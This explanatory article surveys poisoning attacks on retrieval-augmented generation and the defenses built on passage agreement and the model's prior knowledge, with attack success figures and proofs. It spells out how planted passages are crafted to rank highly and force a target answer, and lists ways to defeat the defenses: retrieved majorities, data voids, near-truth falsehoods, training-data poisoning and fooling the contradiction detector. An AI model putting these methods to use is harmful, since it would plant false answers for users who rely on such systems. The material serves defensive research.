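# Adaptive attacks on retrieval defenses that rely on agreement and prior knowledge

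## Poisoned documents and the two signals used to resist them

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which has gaps and goes out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) compensates for both problems by fetching documents for each question and giving them to the model along with the question. Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and many companies' internal assistants work this way.

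Anyone who can get a document into the collection can influence the answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that such an attacker need not touch the model or the user's prompt. Many defenses look for agreement, either among the retrieved documents or between the documents and the answer the model would have given without them. Both kinds of agreement are useful evidence, but an attacker who knows that a defense relies on them can try to create them.

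### How a RAG system answers

Suppose someone asks in what year the Varnholt Bridge, an invented example, opened, and the true answer is 1931. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard system into two stages. In the retrieval stage, a neural network called an encoder turns the question and every passage in the collection into separate lists of numbers. The system scores each passage by how close its numbers are to the question's and keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. Experiments often set k to 5. In the generation stage, the system puts those passages into the model's prompt with the question and an instruction, and the model writes an answer. When the collection is the web, a search engine retrieves the passages.

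The similarity score measures only whether a passage is about the bridge, and a basic system then treats passages that score well as evidence without testing whether they are true.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, February 2024) introduced an attack that *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG designs, calls the first systematic attack of this type. The models it targeted, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, are now outdated, but later attacks and defenses still use its method as a baseline.

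Their attacker picks a question and a target answer, say 1958 for the bridge, and writes poisoned passages to produce it. Each passage must rank highly enough to enter the top-k and must lead the model to the target answer. These requirements can conflict, since a passage that merely repeated the question would rank very well but would not lead the model to that answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from a part that secures the ranking and a part that makes the false claim. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the ranking part alone produced the target answer for 3% of questions, the claim alone for 69%, and the two together for 97%. The claim does fairly well by itself because a text about a topic already resembles questions about that topic. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the claim alone ranked so well that the ranking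 part was unnecessary.

In the main experiment, the attacker planted five passages per question in collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and the model read the top five texts retrieved. PaLM 2 gave the attacker's target answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. Without an attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

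Those figures need some care. With five planted passages and five places, poison filled nearly the whole context: on Natural Questions, 96% of the passages the model read came from the attacker. There was hardly any true evidence left for it to prefer. A separate experiment by Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned passages among the five, with these shares of questions receiving the target answer:

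| Poisoned passages in the top five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

So a single poisoned passage among four clean ones still led the model to give the target answer about half the time. A larger share of clean passages helped only up to a point. When the model read 50 passages, about a tenth of them poisoned, it still gave the target answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions.

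Newer models weaken the original attack but do not make it harmless. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran it with five passages against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and got the target answer on 96 of 100 HotpotQA questions. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tried the one-passage version against GPT-5.5 and measured success rates of 46%, 46% and 30% on the same three datasets, using only questions that the system answered correctly without the attack. *Architecture Matters* also cites a benchmark in which systems built on Claude resisted much better than others.

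### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the threat model of Zhurekbay and colleagues, the deployer runs the retriever, the model and the system prompt, but takes in documents from websites, wikis and outside suppliers. The attacker can publish or edit text in those places, but cannot change the model's weights or the retriever, or access a user's session. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

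An attacker has partial control over ranking. They can write with the likely question in mind, or use search engine optimization to push a page upward. Some products use publicly available retrievers, so an attacker can study a copy and tune text against it. Researchers call this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no such access.

Attack budgets differ considerably between experiments, and comparisons of their results have to account for this. *DenialRAG* permits one passage of at most 100 words, while *PoisonedRAG* permits five passages. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give their attacker a fixed number of passages, with any content, at any position in the results, which is more control than a real attacker is likely to have. They chose this attacker because a guarantee that holds against it also holds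 against weaker ones with the same number of passages.

All of this assumes that the attacker does not alter the training data. Zou and colleagues make this assumption, as do most later defenses.

### How researchers keep score

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions on which the model gives the target answer. It needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly when there is no attack, and closed-book accuracy, the share it answers correctly from its prior alone. The prior is what the model would answer from its weights, without any retrieved text.

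In a hypothetical example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without documents (40% closed-book accuracy) and 70 with clean documents (70% clean accuracy), so retrieval adds 30 points. An attacker then plants passages for all 100 questions. The passages reach the top five for 80 questions, and the model gives the attacker's target answer to 48 of those and to none of the other 20. ASR is therefore 48%, while exposure-conditional ASR, which counts only the 80 questions where planted passages reached the top five, is 60%. If a defense discards every retrieved document, ASR falls almost to zero, but accuracy falls to 40% and the 30-point gain from retrieval is lost.

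In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions and found closed-book accuracy of 15.5%, clean accuracy of 32.8% and exposure-conditional ASR of 57.6%. Their results also show why exposure should be measured separately. In their main setup, they added the planted passages to the list of candidates just before the final ranking, and 94.1% of questions were exposed to poison. When they put the passages into the searchable collection instead, where the attack had to survive the whole search, exposure fell to 76.6%, but exposure-conditional ASR fell only to 51.3%. The full search therefore kept the poison away from some questions but did little to protect those it still reached.

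ASR can also make a defense look more secure than it is. A refusal usually counts as a failed attack, so a system that declines most questions looks secure. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that none of the papers it reviews reports how often the defended system refused.

String matching produces the opposite error because it counts any answer that contains the target answer as a success, even one that mentions 1958 only to reject it. For one defense on HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong counted 60 successes in 100 by string matching both with and without the defense, so the defense looked useless. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, the counts were 35 without the defense and 11 with it, with about ten answers in each condition left uncertain. String matching is less of a problem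 when undefended models give short answers. Zou and colleagues checked their results by hand and measured a 92% success rate for GPT-4, compared with 97% by string matching. String matching overcounts mainly when a defense prompts the model to discuss the suspicious passage.

### Agreement among passages, agreement with the prior

Zou and colleagues tried several simple defenses, and none helped much. Rewording the question before retrieval lowered ASR on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, because a language model had worded each passage differently. They also couldn't detect the poisoned passages by poor writing, since these read as fluently as ordinary text. All of these methods rely on a passage's form or its match to the question, and a well-written false passage can be normal in both respects.

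A defender can compare a retrieved claim only with the other retrieved passages and the model's prior knowledge. The defender has no verified answer to check the claim against, because a system that already had one would not need to search for it.

The case for relying on agreement among passages is clearest in web search. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker can get a few pages into the top results but is unlikely to capture all of them, because the search engine itself is trustworthy. If four pages date the bridge to 1931 and one to 1958, the odd one out is probably wrong. But if all five go into one prompt, a single forceful passage can sway the whole answer. Isolate-then-aggregate methods address this by having the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately and then combining the answers. RobustRAG, the defense that Xiang and colleagues propose, works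 this way, while ReliabilityRAG looks for a reliable set of passages that do not contradict one another.

The argument holds only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. An honest page about the bridge that never mentions its opening date does not count as useful, so two planted passages among five can be enough to break this condition. Xiang and colleagues observe that when the condition fails, even a person could not get the right answer from the passages alone.

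Agreement with the model's prior knowledge does not depend on how many passages make the same claim. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to check for it. The model first answers the question without documents. It then summarizes each passage's claim and judges whether the claim is compatible with its own answer, contradicts it, or is uncertain. The system drops a passage only if it strongly contradicts that answer and shows no sign of being a legitimate update. Because the model judges each passage separately, repeating the false date across five pages does not help the attacker at this step. If the attacker cannot alter the training data, the prior is one source that the attacker did not write. TrustRAG also uses the model's own knowledge to filter passages, and Astute RAG reconciles passages with it.

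Checking documents against a model's prior knowledge works best on questions where the model least needs the documents. Li and colleagues note that signals of what a model knows are least informative when it needs retrieval because it lacks the answer. People add retrieval largely because they do not trust the model's memory, and Xiang and colleagues leave prior knowledge out of their analysis for that reason.

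Still, both signals are sensible against a careless attacker. A single page with a wildly wrong date contradicts the other pages, and it also contradicts the model's prior knowledge if the model has learned about the bridge.

### The attacker who knows the defense

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Security researchers insist on testing against such attackers because defenses tested without them have a poor record. Xiang and colleagues refer to countless defenses whose claims failed under stronger adaptive attacks, and *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) also notes that static evaluations overstate robustness.

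Munir and colleagues distinguish an attacker who is unaware of their defense, one who knows its general design, one who also knows which auxiliary model it uses to compare passages, and one who knows everything, including the thresholds and the model's own closed-book answer. Against attackers unaware of it, the defense cut ASR on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. Attackers who knew the general design and reworded their passages to get around it achieved 32%. Adding the check against the prior reduced this to 15%. The researchers did not test the two better-informed attackers, so 15% is not a worst case.

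The bridge example shows four ways to defeat the two signals. First, an attacker can fill the results with differently worded pages that all say 1958. If these make up more than half of the top-k (a retrieved majority), a vote among passages favors the false date. Second, the bridge may be so obscure that the model never learned when it opened, so 1958 contradicts nothing the model knows. If little has been written about the bridge (a data void), there are also few unpoisoned pages to counter the false ones. Third, if the model does remember 1931, the attacker can claim 1933 instead of 1958. A check for strong contradictions may let through such a near-prior falsehood. The fourth way breaks the usual assumption about training data: the attacker plants 1958 both in the pages the system retrieves and in text that developers later use to train the model. If the model learns the false date, comparing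 its memory with the search results won't reveal the error.

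## What voting defenses guarantee and where the guarantee stops

Testing a defense against attacks shows only how it fares against those attacks. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that no attack within a stated budget can push answer quality below a given level. In RAG, the budget is usually k′ of the k passages that the model reads. Xiang and colleagues gave the first such proof for free-text answers, using their defense RobustRAG. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defense, the model, the collection and the question.

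The proof depends on isolation: when the model answers from each of ten passages separately, one poisoned passage can spoil only one answer.

### How RobustRAG combines separate answers

RobustRAG first groups passages that are next to each other in the ranking. The default group size is one, so ten passages make ten groups. Larger groups give the model more text to read at once, but they leave fewer groups, and a single poisoned passage spoils its whole group. With all ten passages in one group, RobustRAG becomes ordinary RAG.

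The model then answers the question once per group, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. The number of answers other than "I don't know" is n.

RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer (mainly nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, and phrases built from them) and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Counting identical answers would not work well, because "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" are different strings. An answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the keyword, so k′ poisoned passages can raise any count by at most k′.

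The filter keeps a keyword if its count reaches the threshold min(αn, β), where n is the number of real answers, α is a fraction and β is a whole number. In one set of experiments, Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.3 and β = 3. With ten real answers, a keyword needs a count of three. With five, the threshold drops to 1.5, so two answers are enough. Without this adjustment, a question that few passages address could lose all its keywords. But the adjustment also weakens the filter on those questions. With three real answers, the threshold is 0.9, so any keyword from a single answer gets through.

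Finally, the model answers the question again, this time from an alphabetical list of the surviving keywords. It receives neither the passages nor the counts, so a poisoned passage can affect the final answer only by changing which keywords are on the list.

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG has a second variant that combines the passages while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. For each token, this variant computes the probabilities separately for each passage and adds them up. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin η, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each poisoned passage adds at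 most 1 to any token's total. Xiang and colleagues set η to 0 for short answers and to 1 or 4 for biographies, because grammar and context determine many of the words in a long text even without the passages.

### From a vote to a proof

The certificate is easiest to derive for multiple-choice questions, where the system can simply count votes. When an attacker injects k′ passages into the top-k, they push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, and k − k′ honest passages remain. Suppose the leading answer has a votes among these and the runner-up has b. The attacker can raise the runner-up to b + k′ votes but cannot take any away from the leader. The leader therefore wins, whatever the attacker writes, if

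a − b > k′.

In the bridge question with k = 10 and one injected passage, nine honest passages remain. If six support 1931 and two support 1913, 1931 leads by four votes, and the attacker can only reduce that lead to three. If no honest passage supports a rival answer, b is zero and the correct answer needs more than k′ votes.

Free-text answers need more work, because the final answer comes from a model reading a keyword list. The solution is to work out every list the attacker could bring about. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 3 and k′ = 1. Of the nine honest passages, five yield 1931, two repeat an old misprint and yield 1913, and two yield no answer. If the injected passage yields an answer too, n is 8 and the threshold is 2.4. The dates then fall into three classes:

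- 1931 has a count of five and survives whatever the attacker does.
- 1958 has a count of zero. The attacker can raise it to one, which is too low, so it never survives.
- 1913 has a count of two. The attacker can lift it over the threshold by repeating it, or leave it out.

Two lists are possible, one with 1931 alone and one with both 1931 and 1913. If the injected passage yields no answer, the threshold is 2.1 and only 1931 meets it. The certification program runs the model on each list and records the worst result. If the model answers correctly from both, the question counts as certified. Each additional borderline keyword doubles the number of possible lists, so the program stops and records no guarantee when there are more than 15 borderline keywords.

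Certifying the decoding variant means checking the leading token's margin at every step. When η is 0, a form of the voting rule applies to each token, so the leader's total must exceed the runner-up's by more than k′. When η is larger, the attacker can decide, within a middle range of margins, whether the system writes the leading token or the one the model would choose without passages. The program follows both possibilities and builds a tree of possible answers. Certification fails if the attacker could force an arbitrary token at any step.

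These programs need clean passages and the correct answer as input. They can establish a benchmark score, but a deployed system cannot run them on live search results to check whether a particular answer is safe.

### What RobustRAG certifies

In the main experiments, Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions per question-answering dataset, retrieved ten passages for each with Google Search, and allowed one malicious passage. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation reached 71% clean accuracy and 38% certified accuracy, while ordinary RAG reached 69% clean accuracy and had no certified accuracy. Without retrieval, the model answered 8% correctly.

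| Mistral-7B, ten passages | Clean accuracy | Certified, one passage injected | Certified, one passage rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 62% | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61% | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 62% | 29% | 13% |

The values in the last column are lower because an attacker who can rewrite existing passages can remove the best honest one, whereas an injected passage only pushes out the lowest-ranked one.

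The 38% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because for 38 of the 100 questions no single injected passage, whatever its wording or position, can prevent a correct answer. RobustRAG gets another 29 wrong even without an attack. The proof fails for the remaining 33 or so, but a successful attack on them may not exist. When Xiang and colleagues tried an attack modeled on PoisonedRAG, with one passage that repeated its false claim ten times, RobustRAG still answered 72% of questions correctly. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15%. Accuracy under the best possible one-passage attack therefore lies between 38% and 72%. Both figures are slightly too high, since string matching accepts a right answer even when a wrong one appears alongside it.

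The guarantee weakens as the attacker adds more malicious passages. With three among ten, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is above 50%, but with five it is zero on every task. Retrieving more passages helps, although the gain shrinks beyond about ten because lower-ranked pages are less relevant.

RobustRAG can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With GPT-3.5, keyword aggregation lowered clean accuracy on RealtimeQA from 65% to 56%. Isolating passages especially hurts accuracy when a question combines facts from several pages, because no single passage then contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that RobustRAG with Mistral-7B had 57% clean accuracy on such questions from HotpotQA, against 73% for ordinary RAG.

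### ReliabilityRAG and the largest consistent set

RobustRAG's final answer comes from a few keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with RobustRAG, uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust. The model then reads those passages in full.

As before, the model answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that yield no answer. A second, smaller model then compares every pair of answers and estimates whether they contradict each other. The system builds a graph in which each passage is a point and a line connects any two passages whose answers conflict. It then looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set, which corresponds to the largest group of passages that do not contradict one another. With 20 passages there are about a million subsets,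 and an ordinary processor can check them all in milliseconds.

Search rank breaks ties between equally large consistent sets. Suppose passages 1 and 4 date a bridge to 1931, while passages 2 and 3 date it to 1958. Each pair is consistent, and the system picks 1 and 4 because passage 1 ranks highest.

Keeping the full text helps with long answers. Shen and colleagues report that biographies written by GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with ordinary RAG. With one false passage ranked first of ten, the same model answered 70% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 45% without a defense.

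Unlike RobustRAG's, this guarantee covers which passages reach the final prompt and does not directly ensure a correct answer. In the ideal case, the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and fewer than half the passages are malicious. The honest passages then form a consistent majority. Each malicious passage contradicts every honest one, so any consistent set that includes a malicious passage contains only malicious passages and is smaller. The largest consistent set is therefore exactly the set of honest passages.

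Real detectors make mistakes, and Theorem 1 of the paper allows for them. It has three conditions, in which m is the number of honest passages, μ is a constant below one half and δ is a small positive constant:

- The attacker corrupts at most one fifth of the k passages.
- The detector reports a false contradiction between two honest answers with probability below μ/m.
- It misses a contradiction between an honest and a malicious answer with probability below ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em), where e is about 2.718.

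If these conditions hold and k is large enough, the probability that a malicious passage enters the selected set shrinks exponentially as k grows. With eight honest passages out of ten and μ = 0.25, the second condition allows a false alarm rate of about 3%, and the third allows a miss rate somewhat under 23%.

The proof has two parts. First, a large honest set remains because false alarms are rare and each one removes at most one honest passage. Second, a malicious passage can join a set that large only if the detector misses its contradiction with every honest passage in the set, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of honest passages.

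The second condition becomes harder to meet as the number of honest passages grows. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it can hold only if there are fewer than ten honest passages, yet the theorem's conclusion is about large k. Simulations provide better evidence for realistic numbers of passages. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random contradiction graphs for each setting, with 5% false alarms and either 20% or 40% misses. Malicious passages almost never entered the largest set until they made up more than about three of ten passages, or seven of 20.

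Both the proof and the simulations assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic when the attacker is deliberate. If the detector misses the contradiction between a planted claim and one page that says 1931, it will probably miss it for other pages that say the same thing. An obvious way to exploit this is to plant falsehoods that differ only slightly from the truth.

### Useful passages are what count

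In practice, the correct answer often gets far fewer than k votes from honest pages. Shen and colleagues measured the share of pages returned by Google that contained the correct answer word for word. It averaged 26% for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Some of the other pages may express the answer differently, but a typical top ten seems to contain only two or three clearly useful pages.

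Suppose the top ten results for the bridge question are three honest pages that give the opening date as 1931, three honest pages that don't mention it, and four planted pages that give it as 1958. The planted pages are 40% of the results, which is not a majority. But the three pages without a date yield "I don't know" and are dropped from the vote, so 1958 wins four to three.

The next table shows the outcome as the number of planted pages rises from one to four. The three useful pages stay in place, and uninformative pages fill the other positions. We use α = 0.3 and β = 3 for RobustRAG and assume a perfect contradiction detector for ReliabilityRAG.

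| Planted pages | Simple vote | Dates on RobustRAG's keyword list | Date in ReliabilityRAG's chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931, by 3 to 1 | 1931 | 1931 |
| 2 | 1931, by 3 to 2 | 1931 and 1958 | 1931 |
| 3 | Tie | 1931 and 1958 | Whichever date the top-ranked useful or planted page gives |
| 4 | 1958, by 4 to 3 | 1931 and 1958 | 1958 |

As the certificate predicts, the simple vote withstands two injected passages but fails against three, because 1931 leads by three votes to none among the honest passages. RobustRAG's keyword filter lets the false date through with only two injected passages, because its threshold falls when few passages yield an answer. The true date also passes the filter, so the model has to choose between the two dates with no count of how many passages supported each, and the certificate offers no protection.

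In the last row, ReliabilityRAG selects the planted pages even if the three useful pages are ranked first, second and third, because it uses rank only to break ties and there is no tie here.

A better way of counting would not solve the problem. Suppose four pages say a bridge opened in 1958 and three say it opened in 1931. An attacker could have planted either the four or the three. If the pages look alike in every other respect, a system that considers only the pages receives the same evidence in both cases. It must give the same answer, so it will be wrong in one of them.

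Xiang and colleagues accept this limit for their defense and do not try to protect questions where malicious passages equal or outnumber the useful honest ones. They focus on one malicious passage among ten so that most of their questions stay within the limit. They set aside the model's own knowledge. They also exclude rankings and timestamps as evidence because attackers can manipulate both.

The number of useful pages also matters when interpreting results for larger attacks. Before testing attacks with several malicious passages, Shen and colleagues replaced every page that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that had it, so all ten pages were useful. When they planted malicious instructions in the four lowest-ranked pages, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. If only two or three pages had been useful, four malicious ones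 would have outnumbered them.

### Whether search rank can rescue the vote

Shen and colleagues reply that an attacker should find it much harder to reach the top of the search results than the bottom, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. On this view, rank is evidence about reliability, and a defense that ignores it discards useful information. Xiang and colleagues excluded rank on the opposite assumption.

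Tie-breaking makes little use of rank. A second version of ReliabilityRAG, designed for longer lists, relies on rank much more. It draws 20 random samples of two passages each from the top 50, and each passage is 10% less likely to be selected than the one above it. The model answers from each sample, and the system looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. The total selection weight of the poisoned passages now matters, rather than their number. The lowest 25 positions together carry about 7% of the weight, while the top four carry about 35%. An attacker who captured the top four would have at least one passage in more than half the samples, on average.

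If poisoned passages hold 10% of the weight, a sample of two passages is clean 81% of the time. Shen and colleagues calculate that the chance that fewer than half of the 20 samples are clean is then at most about 2%. A single poisoned passage ranked first has roughly 10% of the weight. Yet when they planted a malicious instruction in the first-ranked passage on RealtimeQA, that passage ended up in the final selection for 61% of questions. They partly blame irrelevant pages. Once samples without an answer drop out, the poisoned passage accounts for much more of what is left, so the useful-passage problem affects weighted sampling as well as voting.

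The method works much better against poisoned passages that rank lower in the retrieval results. The same passage entered the final selection for 12% of questions when it ranked 25th and for less than 1% when it ranked 50th. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell from about 22% with the poison at the top of the ranking to 1% at the bottom. When the poisoned passage ranked first, the attack succeeded less often against RobustRAG than against ReliabilityRAG, which treats the first passage as the most reliable.

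Shen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the contradiction detector. The planted passage led the model to name both the true and the false answer, a response that the detector rarely treats as contradicting the true one. When ranked first, the passage entered the final selection for 72% of questions. Accuracy still did not fall (58%, compared with 55% under the original attack), because the model usually chose the true answer when it also read the honest passages. Making the claim vague enough to pass the filter also made it less persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one adaptive strategy.

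These experiments show how much protection rank provides if attackers cannot reach the top. They do not measure how hard that is, because the researchers chose the attack positions. The researchers also re-sorted Google's results with a model that scores relevance. The argument for relying on rank is most plausible for established search engines and popular questions. It is weaker for a company's internal assistant that ranks documents only by similarity to the question, because ranking there does not depend on the author's reputation. PoisonedRAG filled almost the entire top five in systems of that kind.

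### Later certified schemes

Two defenses from 2026 represent text as vectors and look for the region where most of the evidence lies, instead of comparing written answers.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group as a point in a high-dimensional space. It then finds the smallest ball that is centered on one of these points and contains more than half of them, and selects the group at the center. The model uses a weighted average of that group's passages as its context. With one poisoned passage among the eight, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's target answer to 1% of questions from Natural Questions and answered 62% correctly.

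PRA-RAG needs more than half of the groups of passages to be free of poison, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. Eight passages form 56 possible groups of three. If one passage is poisoned, 35 groups are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 are, and the condition fails even though three quarters of the passages are clean. For groups of three drawn from a long list, the poisoned share of passages has to stay below about 21%.

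The certificate also guarantees less than RobustRAG's does. It limits the angle by which poison can shift the averaged representation, but the answer can still be wrong within that limit. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average certified limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is easily large enough for the meaning to change. To conclude that the chosen group is clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that every group with a poisoned passage lies outside the cluster of clean groups. They acknowledge that large-scale poisoning could get past the defense.

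RAGSentinel measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate language model that reads it after the question. It subtracts the change that all the passages share, which mostly reflects the topic. It then estimates the center of the remaining changes with a geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of extreme points cannot shift far, and keeps the passages closest to that center, up to half of the total. With one poisoned passage among ten, Quan and colleagues measured attack success rates between 3% and 11% across three models, three datasets and three attacks. The filter also sometimes discarded useful evidence. With Llama-3.1-8B and no attack, accuracy on MS-MARCO fell from 86% to 72%.

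The theorem guarantees that every passage the defense keeps is honest, provided that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, the honest ones cluster closely, and the poisoned ones lie far enough from them. The clustering requirement becomes harder to meet as more passages are poisoned, because the proof multiplies the spread among honest passages by k/(k − 2k′), where k′ of the k retrieved passages are poisoned. This factor is 1.25 when one of ten passages is poisoned and 5 when four are.

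In the experiments, the defense failed before poisoned passages made up half of those retrieved. With two poisoned passages among ten, attack success stayed below 14%, but with around four, the model gave the target answer more often than the correct one. This fits a count of only the useful passages, since honest pages that do not address the question would not be expected to cluster around the right answer. The filter detects distance from the majority, so if the planted passages form the larger cluster, the center moves to them and the honest passages become the outliers. This limits Quan and colleagues' argument that a false claim leaves a geometric trace that an attacker cannot easily erase.

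## How defenses consult the model's own knowledge

Voting fails when planted pages outnumber the useful honest ones, but the model's memory can still indicate which answer to believe. If four pages say the Varnholt Bridge opened in 1958 and three say 1931, but the model learned 1931 in training, the system has a reason to prefer 1931.

This is the best argument for consulting memory, but it holds only if the memory is right and the system gives it enough weight against many pages that agree with each other. Astute RAG and TrustRAG both have the model write down what it remembers and compare this with the retrieved passages. Unlike RobustRAG, neither comes with a proof of robustness.

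### How often memory is right

In *ASTUTE RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) compared a model's memory with ordinary search results when there is no attacker. They took 1,042 questions from four datasets and collected ten web passages for each through Google Search. Roughly 70% of the passages did not contain the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered every question with and without the passages.

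For 19.2% of the questions, the answer from memory and the answer from retrieval conflicted and one of them was right. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and retrieval in 52.6%, so retrieval raised overall accuracy only from 54.5% to 55.5%. It lowered accuracy from 82% to 77% on TriviaQA, which asks general questions, and raised it from 30% to 36% on PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects. A system that always picked the better of the two answers would have reached about 65% overall.

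Always trusting the model's memory, or always trusting the retrieved pages, gets about half the conflicts wrong. An attack increases the share of conflicts in which memory is right, because the attacker's target answer is always wrong. If planted pages caused one in five of the conflicts in which one side is right, memory would be right in about 58% of them. Most experiments on defenses attack every question, which makes relying on memory look better than it would in everyday use, where a disagreement often means that the model is mistaken or out of date.

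### Astute RAG

Astute RAG has four steps:

1. The model writes passages from memory that answer the question. Its instructions tell it to admit when it does not know. By default it writes one passage at most.
2. The system adds these passages to the retrieved ones and labels each as internal or external.
3. The model groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones. It condenses each group into a short text that records where the information came from.
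4. The model proposes an answer for each group, assigns it a confidence score and picks the most reliable one.

The third step can run several times. By default it runs once, in the same response as the fourth.

The model judges reliability without a formula, weighing the sources, how many passages agree and how thorough they are. Wang and colleagues give two examples. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, Claude wrote a passage from memory that named the wrong actor, Zachary Levi. One retrieved passage fell into the same group, while four others named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee. The other question was who won the Oscar for best actor when *Titanic* was nominated. The remembered passage and one retrieved passage named Jack Nicholson, and the rest did not answer the question. The model chose Nicholson with 100% confidence,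 whereas ordinary RAG had given no answer.

In the first example, the model's memory was wrong and the agreeing pages corrected it. Four planted pages could override a correct memory in the same way. The remembered passage is only one of eleven, and its label seems to matter little, since removing the source labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%.

Astute RAG works well without an attacker. Claude's overall accuracy rose to 61.7%, and the system picked the right answer in about 80% of conflicts. In another test, where all five passages were unhelpful, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the model answering alone, while Astute RAG came close to the model's own score. However, nobody had written those passages to support a single false answer, so the test does not show how Astute RAG performs when all the passages do.

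### TrustRAG

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter before the memory comparison. PoisonedRAG uses a language model to write several passages that make the same claim about the same question, so they tend to resemble one another more than legitimate pages do. The filter tries to find such a group before the model reads anything.

The defense first turns each retrieved passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The standard K-means algorithm then sorts the passages into two clusters. It assigns each passage to the nearer of two center points, moves each point to the middle of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The defense treats the passages in the tighter cluster as suspect.

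K-means produces two clusters even when no passage is poisoned, so TrustRAG also checks for shared wording. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. If the suspected passages do not overlap enough, the filter keeps them. The thresholds are 0.85 for similarity of meaning and 0.25 for shared wording. On Natural Questions without an attack, the filter kept 85% of clean passages with the wording check and only 53% without it.

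The filter almost never catches a lone planted passage, because such a passage has no near-copy. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed poisoned passages and false alarms, the filter scored 98 with five planted passages and 3 with one. Zhou and colleagues accept this limitation and leave single passages to the second stage.

In that stage, the model generates a text of fewer than 50 words from its own knowledge, or states that it has no answer. It then reads this text alongside the remaining passages and drops any that are irrelevant, conflict with the most consistent information or seem to dictate an answer. It compares what is left with its own text, decides how much to trust the outside information, and answers. The whole process takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG, while RobustRAG takes 11 to 12 times as long.

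The researchers planted one to five PoisonedRAG passages per question and let the model read the top five results. These are their figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, with accuracy first and ASR second:

| Defense | No attack (accuracy) | One planted | Three planted | Five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 27% / 81% | 6% / 94% | 1% / 99% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 54% | 40% / 50% | 19% / 76% | 8% / 89% |
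| Astute RAG | 65% | 65% / 16% | 59% / 30% | 48% / 41% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 66% / 18% | 70% / 7% | 67% / 4% |

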